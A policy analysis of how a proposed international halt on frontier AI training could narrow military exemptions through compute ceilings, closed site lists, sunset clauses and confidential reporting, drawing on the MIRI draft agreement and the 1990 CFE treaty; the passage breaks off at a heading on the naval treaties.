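# Narrower military exemptions to a halt on frontier AI training: compute ceilings, permitted activities, end dates and confidential reporting

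## What a defence exemption to an AI training halt is, and how leakage is measured

A halt on frontier AI training is an international agreement that forbids anyone to train AI models above a set scale. A defence exemption is a clause that frees military or national-security work from some or all of the agreement's limits. No such halt is in force, but researchers have published several draft agreements. An agreement could exempt defence work fully, partly or not at all. Partial exemptions are hard to draft because each lets a different part of the forbidden work continue.

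### Compute and the stages of training

Compute is the processing power used to train or run an AI model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes a worldwide "pause button" on training, describes the total compute used in a training run as a key determinant of what the model can do. Engineers measure that total in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers.

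The arithmetic adjusts a neural network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. In pre-training, a developer runs very large datasets through the network until it learns general patterns of language, code or images. Post-training is any later training that changes the weights again, such as fine-tuning on a narrower set of examples or reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results. Inference is running the trained model without changing its weights, as when a chatbot answers a question or an analyst has a model sort satellite pictures. The same chips can do all three, so it is impossible to tell from a chip count alone which one a military is doing.

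Because chips differ in speed, computing capacity is usually measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip that performs about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision.

### How a compute-based halt would work

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that regards superintelligent AI as an extinction risk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban every training run above 10^24 FLOP. Anyone planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to report it beforehand, hand over the code, give supervised access to the data, and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no permission. A separate, lower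 limit covers the post-training of existing models.

The ban would immediately prohibit training runs of a size already in use. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and by the paper's count between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by the middle of that year. The limit is deliberately low because nobody can predict at what scale a model becomes dangerous, and the paper describes its numbers as guesses that need more study.

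To make the limits verifiable, each state would move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into a declared and monitored facility, and inspectors would track new chips from the factory onwards. A Coalition Technical Body would run the system under an Executive Council, whose first two members would be the United States and China, each with a veto. The 16-chip cut-off is based on how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach the two thresholds. The figures below, from Scher and colleagues, assume 8-bit arithmetic at half the chips' peak speed.

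| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Days to 10^22 FLOP | Days to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 | 731 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 117 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 11.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.012 | 1.2 |
| 100,000 | 0.001 | 0.1 |

Someone with 16 unmonitored chips would need two years to break the ban. Someone with 10,000 would need little more than a day.

Each party promises not to conduct a forbidden training run or permit one by any entity in its jurisdiction, so the limits apply to armies as they do to companies. The Technical Body may authorise carve-outs, and the draft mentions safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that the body's director deems safe. Military work is not on the list, because the draft rests on the premise that superintelligence built by anyone would endanger everyone.

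Militaries do get gentler inspection. At sites that matter to national security, the Technical Body could rely more on automated checks and give foreign inspectors less physical access. Scher and colleagues expect that armed forces and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring at all, even of data centres unrelated to AI. Their proposal would still require proof that no forbidden training happens in those data centres. They also concede that unequal treatment could hurt the agreement if other parties thought it unfair.

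### Blanket exemptions in existing law

The AI rules that governments have adopted so far mostly take the opposite course and leave defence out.

The European Union's AI Act is the clearest example of a defence exemption. Article 2(3), reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* page, excludes AI systems that are placed on the market, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion depends on purpose and applies "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities", so a private contractor qualifies as readily as an army. However, the clause doesn't mention training. A halt would regulate training runs, which take place before a system is put on the market or into service, so copying Article 2(3) would leave it unclear whether the exemption covered them.

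The legislators excluded military systems from the Act because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states and because they considered public international law the more suitable framework for defence, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24* page. Under the same recital, the Act applies to a military system once somebody uses it for civilian purposes, even temporarily.

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with a wider membership than the EU, has an even shorter defence clause in its *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024). Article 3(4) places national defence outside the convention's scope without conditions. For national security, a state need not apply the convention to activities that protect its security interests, on the understanding that they respect international law and democratic institutions. Article 3 also excludes research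 and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. That gap is modest in a convention about the effects of AI on people, but in a halt it would defeat the agreement, because a training run is research on a system not yet available for use. The European Commission (2025) describes the same three exclusions in its proposal for an EU decision on the convention, and traces the defence exclusion to the Council of Europe's Statute.

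The United Nations deals with civilian and military AI separately. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI, whose work is "limited to the non-military domain" under its founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). A parallel General Assembly resolution, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, excludes the civilian domain. The panel issues assessments and has no power to regulate, so its mandate does not exempt anyone from any rule. However, the only scientific body on AI with a UN mandate could not advise on military training under a halt without a new resolution.

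*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found comparable carve-outs across its sample. It left defence out of its count because states often regulate military AI through unpublished instruments, and outsiders cannot tell whether such instruments exist. A blanket defence exemption in a halt would create the same difficulty for the other parties.

### Why governments want an exemption

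The current American case for military AI is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June. It argues that the United States must keep "technical overmatch" against competitors, which have continued to develop and deploy AI for military and intelligence purposes. It does not discuss a halt. Trump directed the armed forces and intelligence agencies to obtain the most advanced commercial models "without delay" and adapt them. Where security or the mission rules out a commercial product, agencies may build their own.

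Several of the orders concern what an exemption would protect. Officials had 90 days to plan computing facilities that meet high security requirements and can support "next-generation AI systems operating at scale", and 120 days to start exchanges of data and models among the agencies. Because the agencies take most of their models from industry, a halt on civilian training would also cut off the supply of better military models. A defence ministry would obviously ask to keep the option of building its own on secure computing facilities.

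Under the memorandum, agencies must ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system on which American forces depend. This directly conflicts with the MIRI draft, in which Scher and colleagues list remote switches as a possible means of verification. The switches would let the Executive Council, which includes China, turn off chips whose use it cannot verify. A government that follows the memorandum could not accept them on its military chips, even if it agreed to the training limits.

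Distrust of the inspecting body adds to distrust of rivals. The Inquirer reported that when the UN scientific panel came up for approval, a US delegate told the Assembly that Washington would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" open to influence by authoritarian regimes. That panel was advisory and confined to civilian AI, so an inspectorate for military training would meet the same objection more strongly.

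### Leakage and its five routes

Leakage is the share of the progress the parties set out to stop that continues because of the exemption. Take three versions of the same period: one with no halt, one with a halt and no exemption, and one with a halt and the exemption. If P stands for the progress in each, then

leakage = (P with exemption − P without exemption) ÷ (P with no halt − P without exemption).

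Zero means that the exemption allows no extra progress, and one means that there is as much progress as there would be with no halt. Progress under an exemption-free halt is subtracted because some would occur under any agreement and shouldn't be attributed to the military exemption. Every figure for leakage is an estimate, because nobody can observe all three scenarios: no halt, a halt with the exemption and a halt without it. The figure also depends on how progress is measured. A common proxy is effective compute, which is the number of operations used in training multiplied by the gain from better methods.

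Progress can get through an exemption by five routes.

The most obvious form of leakage is permitted work. Under a blanket exemption, a defence laboratory may train at any scale. At the speeds in the table above, 10,000 H100-equivalents running for a year would perform about 3 × 10^26 operations, about 300 times the limit for everyone else.

A developer can also relabel civilian work as military by putting an ordinary project under a defence contract. General-purpose models make this easy, since the same model can write software for a bank or an air force. The word "exclusively" in the EU's clause partly guards against this, but the category's limits are unclear. National security is hard to tell from public security in practice, according to an analysis on Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional lawyers.

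Undeclared work is training that a state hides. States could also hide training under a halt with no exemption, so leakage includes only the extra concealment that the exemption makes possible, mainly at military sites that inspectors have no right to enter. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that the research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. Some of the rest belong to known smaller firms or to owners in China, but hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner and could be used for hidden training. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that as the compute needed for a violation shrinks, finding hidden capacity is the first part of enforcement to fail.

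The compute needed to reach a given capability shrinks over time, so better methods are another route for leakage, even under an unchanged limit. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a cap on training compute will not pause AI development, because data and algorithms keep improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given capability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP four years from now would match one of about 8 × 10^25 FLOP today. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research as well as training. An exemption that frees military researchers from those restrictions weakens the halt even if the military never exceeds the compute limit.

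The formula gives a rough estimate of that part. Scher and colleagues also cite Sevilla and Roldán's 2024 estimate that the compute behind frontier models grows four to five times a year. If methods improve threefold a year, effective compute would grow twelve to fifteen times a year without a halt, and three times a year in a military programme held to the old compute limit but free to do research. If a halt without the exemption stopped all growth, and each equal multiplication counts as an equal step, leakage would be between log 3 ÷ log 15 and log 3 ÷ log 12, or 41 to 44 per cent. The true figure could be much lower, because a closed laboratory with capped compute would probably find improvements more slowly than the whole field did, or much higher, because a single invention can match years of ordinary progress. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut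 the operations needed about sevenfold.

Finally, results can pass back to civilian developers as weights, methods, or the knowledge of staff who change jobs. The EU addresses this by applying the AI Act once a military system enters civilian use. In Tech Policy Press' *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital-rights group EDRi objects that by then regulators can no longer fully examine how the developers gathered data and trained the model. Gambula, who also appears in the article, replies that defence systems already have to meet procurement and certification standards. Those standards may address worries about product safety, but they do little for a halt, because certifying a model does not reverse the training that produced it.

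### Four narrower designs

Drafters can narrow a defence exemption with four main tools, used singly or together. A compute ceiling lets a military train models using no more than a declared number of chips or operations. A limit on permitted activities lets it run and fine-tune existing models but not pre-train new ones. A sunset clause ends the exemption on a set date unless the parties renew it. Confidential reporting requires a state to disclose its exempt work to an international body, which keeps the details from the public and, depending on the terms, from the other parties.

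## Deciding which organisations, sites and chips are exempt

These four limits apply only to exempt work, so drafters first have to decide which work is exempt. They could define it by its purpose, by the organisation doing it, or by a closed list of declared sites, or they could approve projects one at a time. Relabelling can defeat any of these approaches. The Soviet Union tried relabelling tanks in 1990, and the dispute that followed is a useful test of the options.

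### Four ways to draw the boundary

The EU's AI Act exempts work by its purpose. A purpose test covers the work that governments want to protect, and it still applies when a ministry reorganises or hires a new contractor. But inspectors can't see purpose in a training run, because pre-training a model for war planning uses much the same chips, code and text as pre-training one for office work. The clearest sign that a developer had passed off civilian training as military would be the sale of the model to civilian customers, and by then the training would be over. A sharp rise in the share of compute claimed for defence would give an earlier warning. If a state used a twentieth of its training compute for defence before the halt and claims half of it afterwards, the other parties can ask why.

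Exempting named organisations is simpler to apply, because armies and intelligence agencies have legal identities, budgets and staff. However, each state controls how its own government is organised, and could put a civilian laboratory under its defence ministry by decree, without moving any chips. Other parties might notice the transfer of staff and money, but they couldn't object unless the agreement also fixed the size of the exempt body. Excluding contractors from the exemption would deprive the military of the companies that build most of its models, while including them would let any company become exempt by signing a defence contract.

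A closed list attaches the exemption to particular buildings and the chips inside them. Much of the record-keeping this requires is already in the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues, which would give each state 120 days to register the location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers of the chips in every cluster above the 16-chip cut-off. States would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A drafter could mark some entries in the register as exempt. A state that wanted to relabel a civilian cluster as exempt would then have to move its chips to a marked site, and either the transfer notice or a mismatch in the serial numbers would reveal the move.

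One objection is that rivals would learn from the list where a military keeps its computers. The 1991 START I treaty on nuclear arms offers a precedent for handling this, since it included a classified agreement on exchanging site coordinates, as Scher and colleagues note.

Engineers from a civilian company could log in to an exempt site remotely, so the agreement would also have to restrict who may use the chips.

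Approving projects one at a time is the narrowest method. An international body examines each training run before it starts and exempts that run alone. The body could detect relabelling by comparing the code it approved with the code the developer ran. The drawback is a loss of secrecy, because the developer has to describe a military model to a body that includes its rivals.

### Three hard cases

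The differences matter most where military and civilian work share people or machines.

| Boundary | Commercial laboratory training under a defence contract | National laboratory with civilian and weapons work | Intelligence agency renting commercial cloud capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Exempt if the contract is military | Exempt run by run, on the laboratory's own word | Exempt wherever it rents |
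| Organisation | Covered by the halt, unless contractors are exempt too | All exempt or all covered | Unclear, since the agency is exempt and the cloud company is not |
| Closed list | Exempt only on listed chips | Exempt only in the listed cluster | Covered by the halt, unless the list names the provider's hall |
| Project approval | Exempt for one run | Exempt for one run | Exempt for one run, if the agency discloses it |

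With the commercial laboratory, the main question is who keeps the model. A company that kept the weights would own a frontier model built at public expense while the halt held back its competitors, so every developer would want a defence contract. A closed list helps if the agreement also requires the weights to stay at the listed site, but the company's engineers could still take what they have learned back to civilian work.

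A national laboratory may run weapons simulations and open science on the same machine in the same week. The practical answer is to require a separate weapons cluster at any laboratory that wants an exemption, though this costs more because idle chips in one cluster can't be used for the other's work. Scher and colleagues ask states not to house AI chips with unrelated computers, and cite a similar rule in START I, which kept long-range missiles away from space-launch sites to make monitoring easier.

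Rented cloud capacity is the hardest of the three. One check in the MIRI draft requires a cluster's operator to declare what its chips are doing, and here the operator is the cloud company. An intelligence agency would not want that company to describe a classified job to foreign inspectors. Yet if the company could just answer "exempt", chips would move in and out of the exemption by the hour and nobody could count them. A closed list avoids this by requiring the company to set aside a fixed hall for exempt training. The agency could still rent ordinary capacity to run existing models, which the halt allows.

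### The treaty on conventional forces in Europe

The 22 members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe on 19 November 1990. It limited each alliance to 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains, according to the treaty text published by the Federation of American Scientists.

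Article III excluded seven categories of equipment from the count:

- items still in manufacture
- items used only for research and development
- historical collections
- decommissioned items awaiting disposal
- items awaiting export
- certain armoured vehicles and helicopters held by internal security forces
- items crossing the area within seven days

A state could use these exclusions only in line with its "normal practices". The US government's commentary, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article III*, gives the example of a state that had kept about 50 tanks for research and then claimed 500, which the other parties could treat as a breach. A state that reported unusually high numbers in more than two successive annual exchanges also had to explain them on request. That timetable would be too slow for AI. If methods improve threefold a year, the same compute would achieve nine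 times as much by the third report as at the first.

The trouble began when the parties exchanged data the day before the signing. The Soviet Union had reassigned three motor rifle divisions to its navy and created new coastal defence forces, according to a history of the treaty published by the Federation of American Scientists. The Soviet Union argued that the treaty did not cover naval units, and it also left out armoured vehicles belonging to the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operated its land-based nuclear missiles. Its first declaration omitted more than 6,000 items in these and other organisations. A correction in February 1991 still omitted almost 5,500, according to the Federation's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements*.

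The Soviet Union had already moved much more equipment out of the treaty area. In its *Statement of the Representative of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991), the Soviet government acknowledged moving 57,300 items east of the Urals between January 1989 and the signing. The table compares both movements with the limits that applied to the Soviet Union alone, which appear in a Senate report reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections and Verification*.

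| | Soviet limit | Soviet declaration, November 1990 | Left out in naval infantry and coastal defence | Moved east of the Urals, 1989–90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 13,150 | 20,694 | 933 | 16,400 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 20,000 | 29,348 | 1,725 | 15,900 |
| Artillery | 13,175 | 13,828 | 1,080 | 25,000 |

The United States refused to ratify the treaty while the naval equipment stayed outside it. According to an account published by the Federation of American Scientists, the Soviet foreign minister asked the United States to reconsider in March 1991, and US Secretary of State James Baker replied, "Twenty-two countries have signed this treaty, and only one has changed the rules." President Gorbachev sent the chief of his general staff to Washington with an offer in May, and all 22 states endorsed a settlement in Vienna on 14 June.

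Neither side gave up its reading of Article III, but in the *Statement by the Government of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991), Moscow agreed to cap the naval and coastal forces at their existing numbers and to make equal cuts elsewhere to keep its total within the limits. The Strategic Rocket Forces could keep up to 1,701 armoured personnel carriers outside the count. From then on, all other land-based equipment of the limited types would count "irrespective of assignment", unless the treaty or its associated documents named an exception.

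The relabelling would have spared the Soviet Union an estimated 22 per cent of the cut. By its own declaration, the Soviet Union had to give up 19,670 items, according to a statement in the report of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. Including the other 5,439 items, held by the naval, coastal and rocket forces, would have raised the total to 25,109. After the settlement, only the rocket forces' carriers were still left out, which lowered the share spared to 7 per cent, or 10 per cent including 753 vehicles that Moscow could take out of the count by replacing half their seats with ammunition racks.

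The settlement did less about the equipment beyond the Urals. Moving it had been legal because nobody had yet signed the treaty, and Moscow attributed the move to its withdrawal from Eastern Europe and its own force reductions. It promised to destroy or convert 14,500 items, about a quarter of what it had moved, by the end of 1995. This promise was only politically binding, while the statement on naval forces was legally binding, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Letter of Transmittal*. Russia missed the deadline, citing the expense, and the other parties accepted a new one of 2000, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Destruction Commitments East of the Urals*.

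Another round of relabelling may have followed. In 1995, *Russia Balks on the CFE, Threatening Regional Security*, by the former Soviet military intelligence officer Lunev, alleged that Moscow had moved army divisions to the interior ministry to escape the limits, and that this had exempted thousands of tanks and artillery pieces. The treaty does not support the claim about tanks and artillery, which counted towards the limits whoever held them. It excluded only lighter armoured vehicles and some helicopters in internal security forces.

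### What a closed list would have changed

A closed list of exempt units would probably have prevented the naval dispute. Article III listed excluded uses, such as research and museum display, but no excluded units, so Moscow could argue that the navy was outside the treaty altogether. The argument had some basis, because the negotiating mandate did not include naval forces and a side declaration exempted land-based naval aircraft. If the treaty had named every exempt unit and its equipment, the other governments would have seen the three divisions during the negotiations, when they could still refuse to sign.

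The list would not have stopped the move across the Urals, because that equipment left the area before any list took effect. It also would not have guaranteed honest figures or settled disagreements about equipment missing from it. American officials eventually put the unexplained gap in the Soviet data at 2,000 to 3,000 items, according to the history published by the Federation of American Scientists. The statement in the Senate report put it at about 18,000.

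Timing would matter even more in an AI halt. If states could name their exempt sites during the 120-day registration period in the MIRI draft, they could use that time to fill the sites with civilian chips. Drafters could prevent this by basing the list on each military's holdings at a date before the talks began, though they would need reliable records for that date. They would also need to limit the number of chips at each site, or a state could keep adding chips to a listed site. Distance gives less protection than it did with tanks. Equipment stored beyond the Urals was far from Western Europe, but a developer can use chips on another continent, including chips in a country that has not joined the halt.

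The phrase "irrespective of assignment" is worth copying. In a halt, it would mean that every AI chip counts, whoever owns or rents it, unless the agreement lists it as exempt. A state claiming an exemption would then have to prove it.

### The carve-out clause in the MIRI draft

The carve-outs in Article IV, paragraph 4 of the MIRI draft are a form of project approval. A carve-out can permit training above 10^24 FLOP under the Technical Body's oversight, or create a presumption of approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The clause sets no maximum size or end date, and it does not define "safe", the standard the body's Director-General applies.

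The wording does not rule out military work, but a defence ministry would have to show that its project was safe rather than that the country needed it. A narrow model that sorts satellite images might qualify on the same grounds as software for self-driving cars. It would be much harder to show that a large general-purpose model was safe, because nobody can confidently predict its abilities before training it. The draft also presumes that any unauthorised development beyond its limits aims at superintelligence, so the ministry would bear the burden of proof.

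The United States and China each hold a veto, so neither could exempt its own military if the other objected, and the ban would stay in place if they deadlocked. But they could agree to approve each other's projects, and no state outside the Executive Council could stop them. A third country could get its own military project exempted only if neither vetoed it.

An earlier version of the clause, *Article IV* on the website If Anyone Builds It, instead required a two-thirds vote of the Executive Council. On a council of two, that also means both must agree. On a council of nine, six votes would be enough, so the other members could approve a carve-out that both the United States and China opposed. The newer version protects the two countries from being outvoted as the council grows. It also lets a carve-out stand without a vote unless a member objects.

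Council members can veto any decision of the Technical Body, presumably including a decision to withdraw a carve-out. A member state could then block the withdrawal of its own carve-out, even if inspectors found that the project had grown far beyond what they approved. A military version of the clause should bar a state from voting on the withdrawal of its own carve-out, and it should specify the chips, the site and the maximum FLOP for each approved run.

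## Setting a ceiling on declared military training compute

Once an agreement has named the exempt sites, its drafters can limit training there. They need a unit for the limit, a share for each country and a rule for changing the limit as AI methods improve.

Take a military that declares 10,000 H100-equivalents for training. Chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that these reach 40 per cent of their peak speed of 10^15 operations a second. Over a year that comes to

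10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds, or just over 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP.

Each chip contributes about 1.25 × 10^22 FLOP a year. An annual ceiling of 10^25 FLOP equals the annual output of about 800 chips, so this military would have to give up or idle more than nine-tenths of its training capacity.

### Chips, runs or operations per year

The civilian limit in the MIRI draft applies to each training run. A military limit of 10^25 FLOP per run would barely restrict the military in the example, which could finish a run every 29 days, or twelve a year, each using ten times the compute allowed for a civilian run. The number of runs matters because developers find better methods largely by trial, and each large run serves as an experiment.

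A developer could also evade the cap by stopping a run just below it, saving the weights and resuming training under a new project name. To prevent this, the agreement would have to count all the compute used to produce a set of weights, including the training of earlier versions.

The ceiling should also count the compute used for "teacher" models. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, which can take far less compute than training from scratch. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), gives the example of DistilBERT, a language model that kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities for 3 per cent of the compute. If only the small model's training counted, most of the compute would go unreported.

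A cap on chips is easier to verify, since inspectors can count hardware, but it doesn't limit how long the chips run. With 800 chips, a military would reach 10^24 FLOP in 37 days, 10^25 in a year and 3 × 10^25 in three years. Epoch AI estimates that commercial runs stop being worthwhile after about nine months, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods. A halt would weaken the incentive to keep runs short. If chips and methods improve more slowly, a developer gains less by waiting, and a military with no other way to get a larger model may let its run continue.

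The number of operations also depends on the number format. This example uses 16-bit arithmetic. At the 8-bit speeds behind the cluster table by Scher and colleagues, the same chips would perform two and a half times as many operations. A military could switch to 8-bit without declaring any new chips. An operation at lower precision is worth somewhat less, so a ceiling in FLOP also needs an agreed conversion between formats.

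An annual limit on operations deals with both repeated runs and faster arithmetic. The military with 10,000 chips would use up an allowance of 10^25 FLOP in 29 days, and for the other eleven months it could only run existing models. The weakness is that a government with this much spare capacity could break the agreement quickly. It could reach twice its yearly allowance within another month, while one with 800 chips would need another year. The limit should also apply to a rolling twelve-month period, because with calendar years a military could use one year's allowance in December and the next year's in January on the same run.

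The table applies each limit for three years, assuming that the military uses all the training it is allowed.

| Limit | Total training over three years | Largest single model | Time needed to train 10^25 FLOP in breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP per run, with 10,000 chips | 3.75 × 10^26 | 10^25 | 29 days |
| 800 chips | 3 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | 1 year |
| 10^25 FLOP per year, with 10,000 chips | 3 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | 29 days |
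| 800 chips, and 10^25 FLOP per model | 3 × 10^25 | 10^25 | 1 year |

The last row is the best of these, and adding an annual limit on operations would stop a military from gaining by changing number formats.

### How 10^25 FLOP compares with the largest runs

OpenAI used nearly 10^27 operations to train GPT-6 Astra, according to New York Times figures cited in *AI Loops 101 (Part 3). Beyond AI Training* (Parekh, 2026). That is about twice the 5 × 10^26 FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for xAI's Grok 4. Nvidia's chief executive said more than 100,000 of the company's newer chips were used for Astra, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used*. A military with 10,000 H100-equivalents would need eight years to repeat the run with the same methods, and one with 800 would need a century.

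But with 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP a year, a military with 10,000 chips could still train one model above 10^26 FLOP every year. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3 was the first model to pass that level, in February 2025, and on current trends there would be about 30 such models by the start of 2027. An allowance of 10^25 FLOP a year would cover two models the size of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train by Scher and colleagues' figures.

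### Equal or proportional shares

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is the best-known case of proportional ceilings. The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy limited their battleship fleets in a ratio of roughly 5:5:3:1.7:1.7, close to the relative strength of their existing fleets. Starting from existing strength made agreement possible, but it gave Japan a lasting grievance. Japan pressed for a higher ratio in cruisers at the London conference of 1930 and demanded equality in 1934. When it didn't get equality, it gave notice that December that it was withdrawing from the treaty, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

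Negotiators would have to decide what proportional shares of compute should be based on. Using existing military clusters would reward whoever built first, while using national computing capacity would overwhelmingly favour the United States. By Epoch AI's count, five American companies held about 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. China, which would have a veto under the MIRI draft, would have no reason to accept a division based on national capacity.

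Equal shares also allow less leakage for the same total, because the capability of a country's best model depends more on its largest run than on the combined compute of all countries' runs. If five countries share 10^26 FLOP a year equally, each can use at most 2 × 10^25. Under the Washington ratio, the two countries with the largest shares would each get about 3.1 × 10^25.

The main problem with equal shares is that allies could pool them. Ten allies with 10^25 FLOP each could pass one set of weights from country to country and train a model with 10^26 FLOP. The cap per model would prevent this if it applied to the alliance as a whole and counted every operation used to produce the model, wherever it took place. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe similarly limited each alliance's total holdings as well as each country's.

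### How fast better methods erode the ceiling

At the threefold yearly improvement in training efficiency that Scher and colleagues cite, a model trained at a fixed ceiling of 10^25 FLOP will, after two years, be as capable as one that would take 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train now. To keep capability constant, the ceiling would have to fall to a third of its level each year, reaching about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP after two years.

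Threefold is a mid-range estimate. The most recent paper, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), pools four measurements into a rate of about 2.5-fold a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. It gives half the weight to the decline in compute needed to run models that reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions. The estimate therefore largely measures gains in inference efficiency and is only an indirect guide to training.

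The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study's range of two- to sixfold for gains in algorithmic efficiency. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates of roughly three- to fourfold, including one by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

Ho's best guess is much higher, tenfold a year, because it includes gains from post-training that most earlier estimates miss. Ho gives an 80 per cent chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reached a similar median of about tenfold by finding newer models that matched older ones with less compute. Individual results ranged from twofold to four-hundredfold, and the paper describes the method as quite unreliable.

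The next table applies four of these rates to the example. "Matching Astra" means that one year's allowance, with the better methods, is as effective as the 10^27 operations used to train GPT-6 Astra.

| Yearly improvement in methods | Worth of 10^25 FLOP after two years | Chips left after two years if the ceiling falls to match | Years to match Astra with 800 chips | Years to match Astra with 10,000 chips |
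|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (Tadepalli's low end) | 2.3 × 10^25 | 356 | 11.4 | 5.1 |
| 2.5-fold (Tadepalli's central estimate) | 6.3 × 10^25 | 128 | 5.0 | 2.3 |
| 3-fold | 9 × 10^25 | 89 | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| 10-fold (Ho's best guess) | 10^27 | 8 | 2.0 | 0.9 |

The tighter ceiling delays the military by 2.3 years at the threefold rate but only 1.1 years at the tenfold rate. At the tenfold rate, a ceiling lowered to keep pace would effectively end the exemption after two years, because the military would be left with eight chips, fewer than the 16 that anyone may keep unmonitored under the MIRI draft.

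MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives an even higher estimate, about 60-fold a year. It measures how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls after some model has reached it. That is arguably the right measure for a military trying to match Astra, because the military can copy published methods and train on the outputs of existing models. At that rate, 800 chips would be enough in a little over a year. The lower rates are more plausible for capabilities beyond the existing frontier, where there is nothing to copy.

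The ceiling may slow its own erosion by algorithmic progress. Some methods help large runs much more than small ones, so part of the measured progress came from developers scaling up. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that efficiency gains over a decade could be as small as 20-fold for runs of 10^16 FLOP, against an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold for the field. A military that can't scale up would miss the gains that appear only in larger runs. However, Ho points out that the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP and that the paper extrapolated to 10^23, so they provide little evidence about a ceiling of 10^25.

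A halt would also leave fewer people working on better methods. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of cumulative research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient. Staff at leading laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold a year. If it had always grown at that rate, all past research would amount to 14 months' work by today's staff. A military laboratory with a tenth of that staff, working alone, would need almost twelve years to double the total. In two years it would make AI only about a fifth more efficient.

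That calculation assumes that civilian research stops and that people do the military's research. Tadepalli mainly discusses research by AI systems, for which inference compute is the important resource. A ceiling on training doesn't limit inference, so a military could run thousands of copies of an existing model as researchers and improve its methods much faster. Drafters who rely on slow erosion would therefore also have to limit the chips a military may use for research.

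### Rules for lowering the ceiling

The simplest rule cuts the ceiling by a fixed fraction every year. Everyone can plan for it, but the fraction probably won't match the rate at which training methods improve. Suppose the ceiling falls to a third of its previous level each year. The military's real allowance would halve every year if methods improved 1.5-fold annually, but more than triple every year if they improved tenfold.

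An international body could instead adjust the ceiling to measured progress. But it would learn about military improvements mainly from the militaries, which would have a good reason not to report them, since each reported improvement would reduce their allowance. The measurements are also noisy. Ho notes that trend lines drawn through a handful of models have produced rates as absurd as 30,000-fold a year. Measured progress is more useful for correcting a fixed schedule every year or two than for replacing it.

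The voting rule may matter more than the formula. Scher and colleagues' draft allows thresholds to change after the agreement takes effect, and it requires few states to approve a change so that it can happen quickly. However, the United States or China could veto a cut to its own military's ceiling. Drafters can avoid this by making the cut automatic unless the council votes to suspend it, so that a veto would block the suspension and keep the cut in place.

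The military ceiling also has to change with the civilian limit. If the ceiling started at 10^25 FLOP a year and fell threefold annually while the civilian limit stayed at 10^24 per run, then after just over two years the military's allowance for a whole year would be smaller than the limit on a single civilian run, and the military would do better to give up the exemption. Setting the military ceiling at a fixed multiple of the civilian limit avoids this and leaves only one number to negotiate.

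Lowering the ceiling on operations takes only a change on paper, but the military would also have to remove chips from the building. At the threefold rate, 800 chips would have to fall to 267 after one year and 89 after two. If all 800 were still there after two years, the military could use up its reduced yearly allowance in 41 days, and the agreement would depend much more on someone noticing in time that it had kept going.

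### The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930

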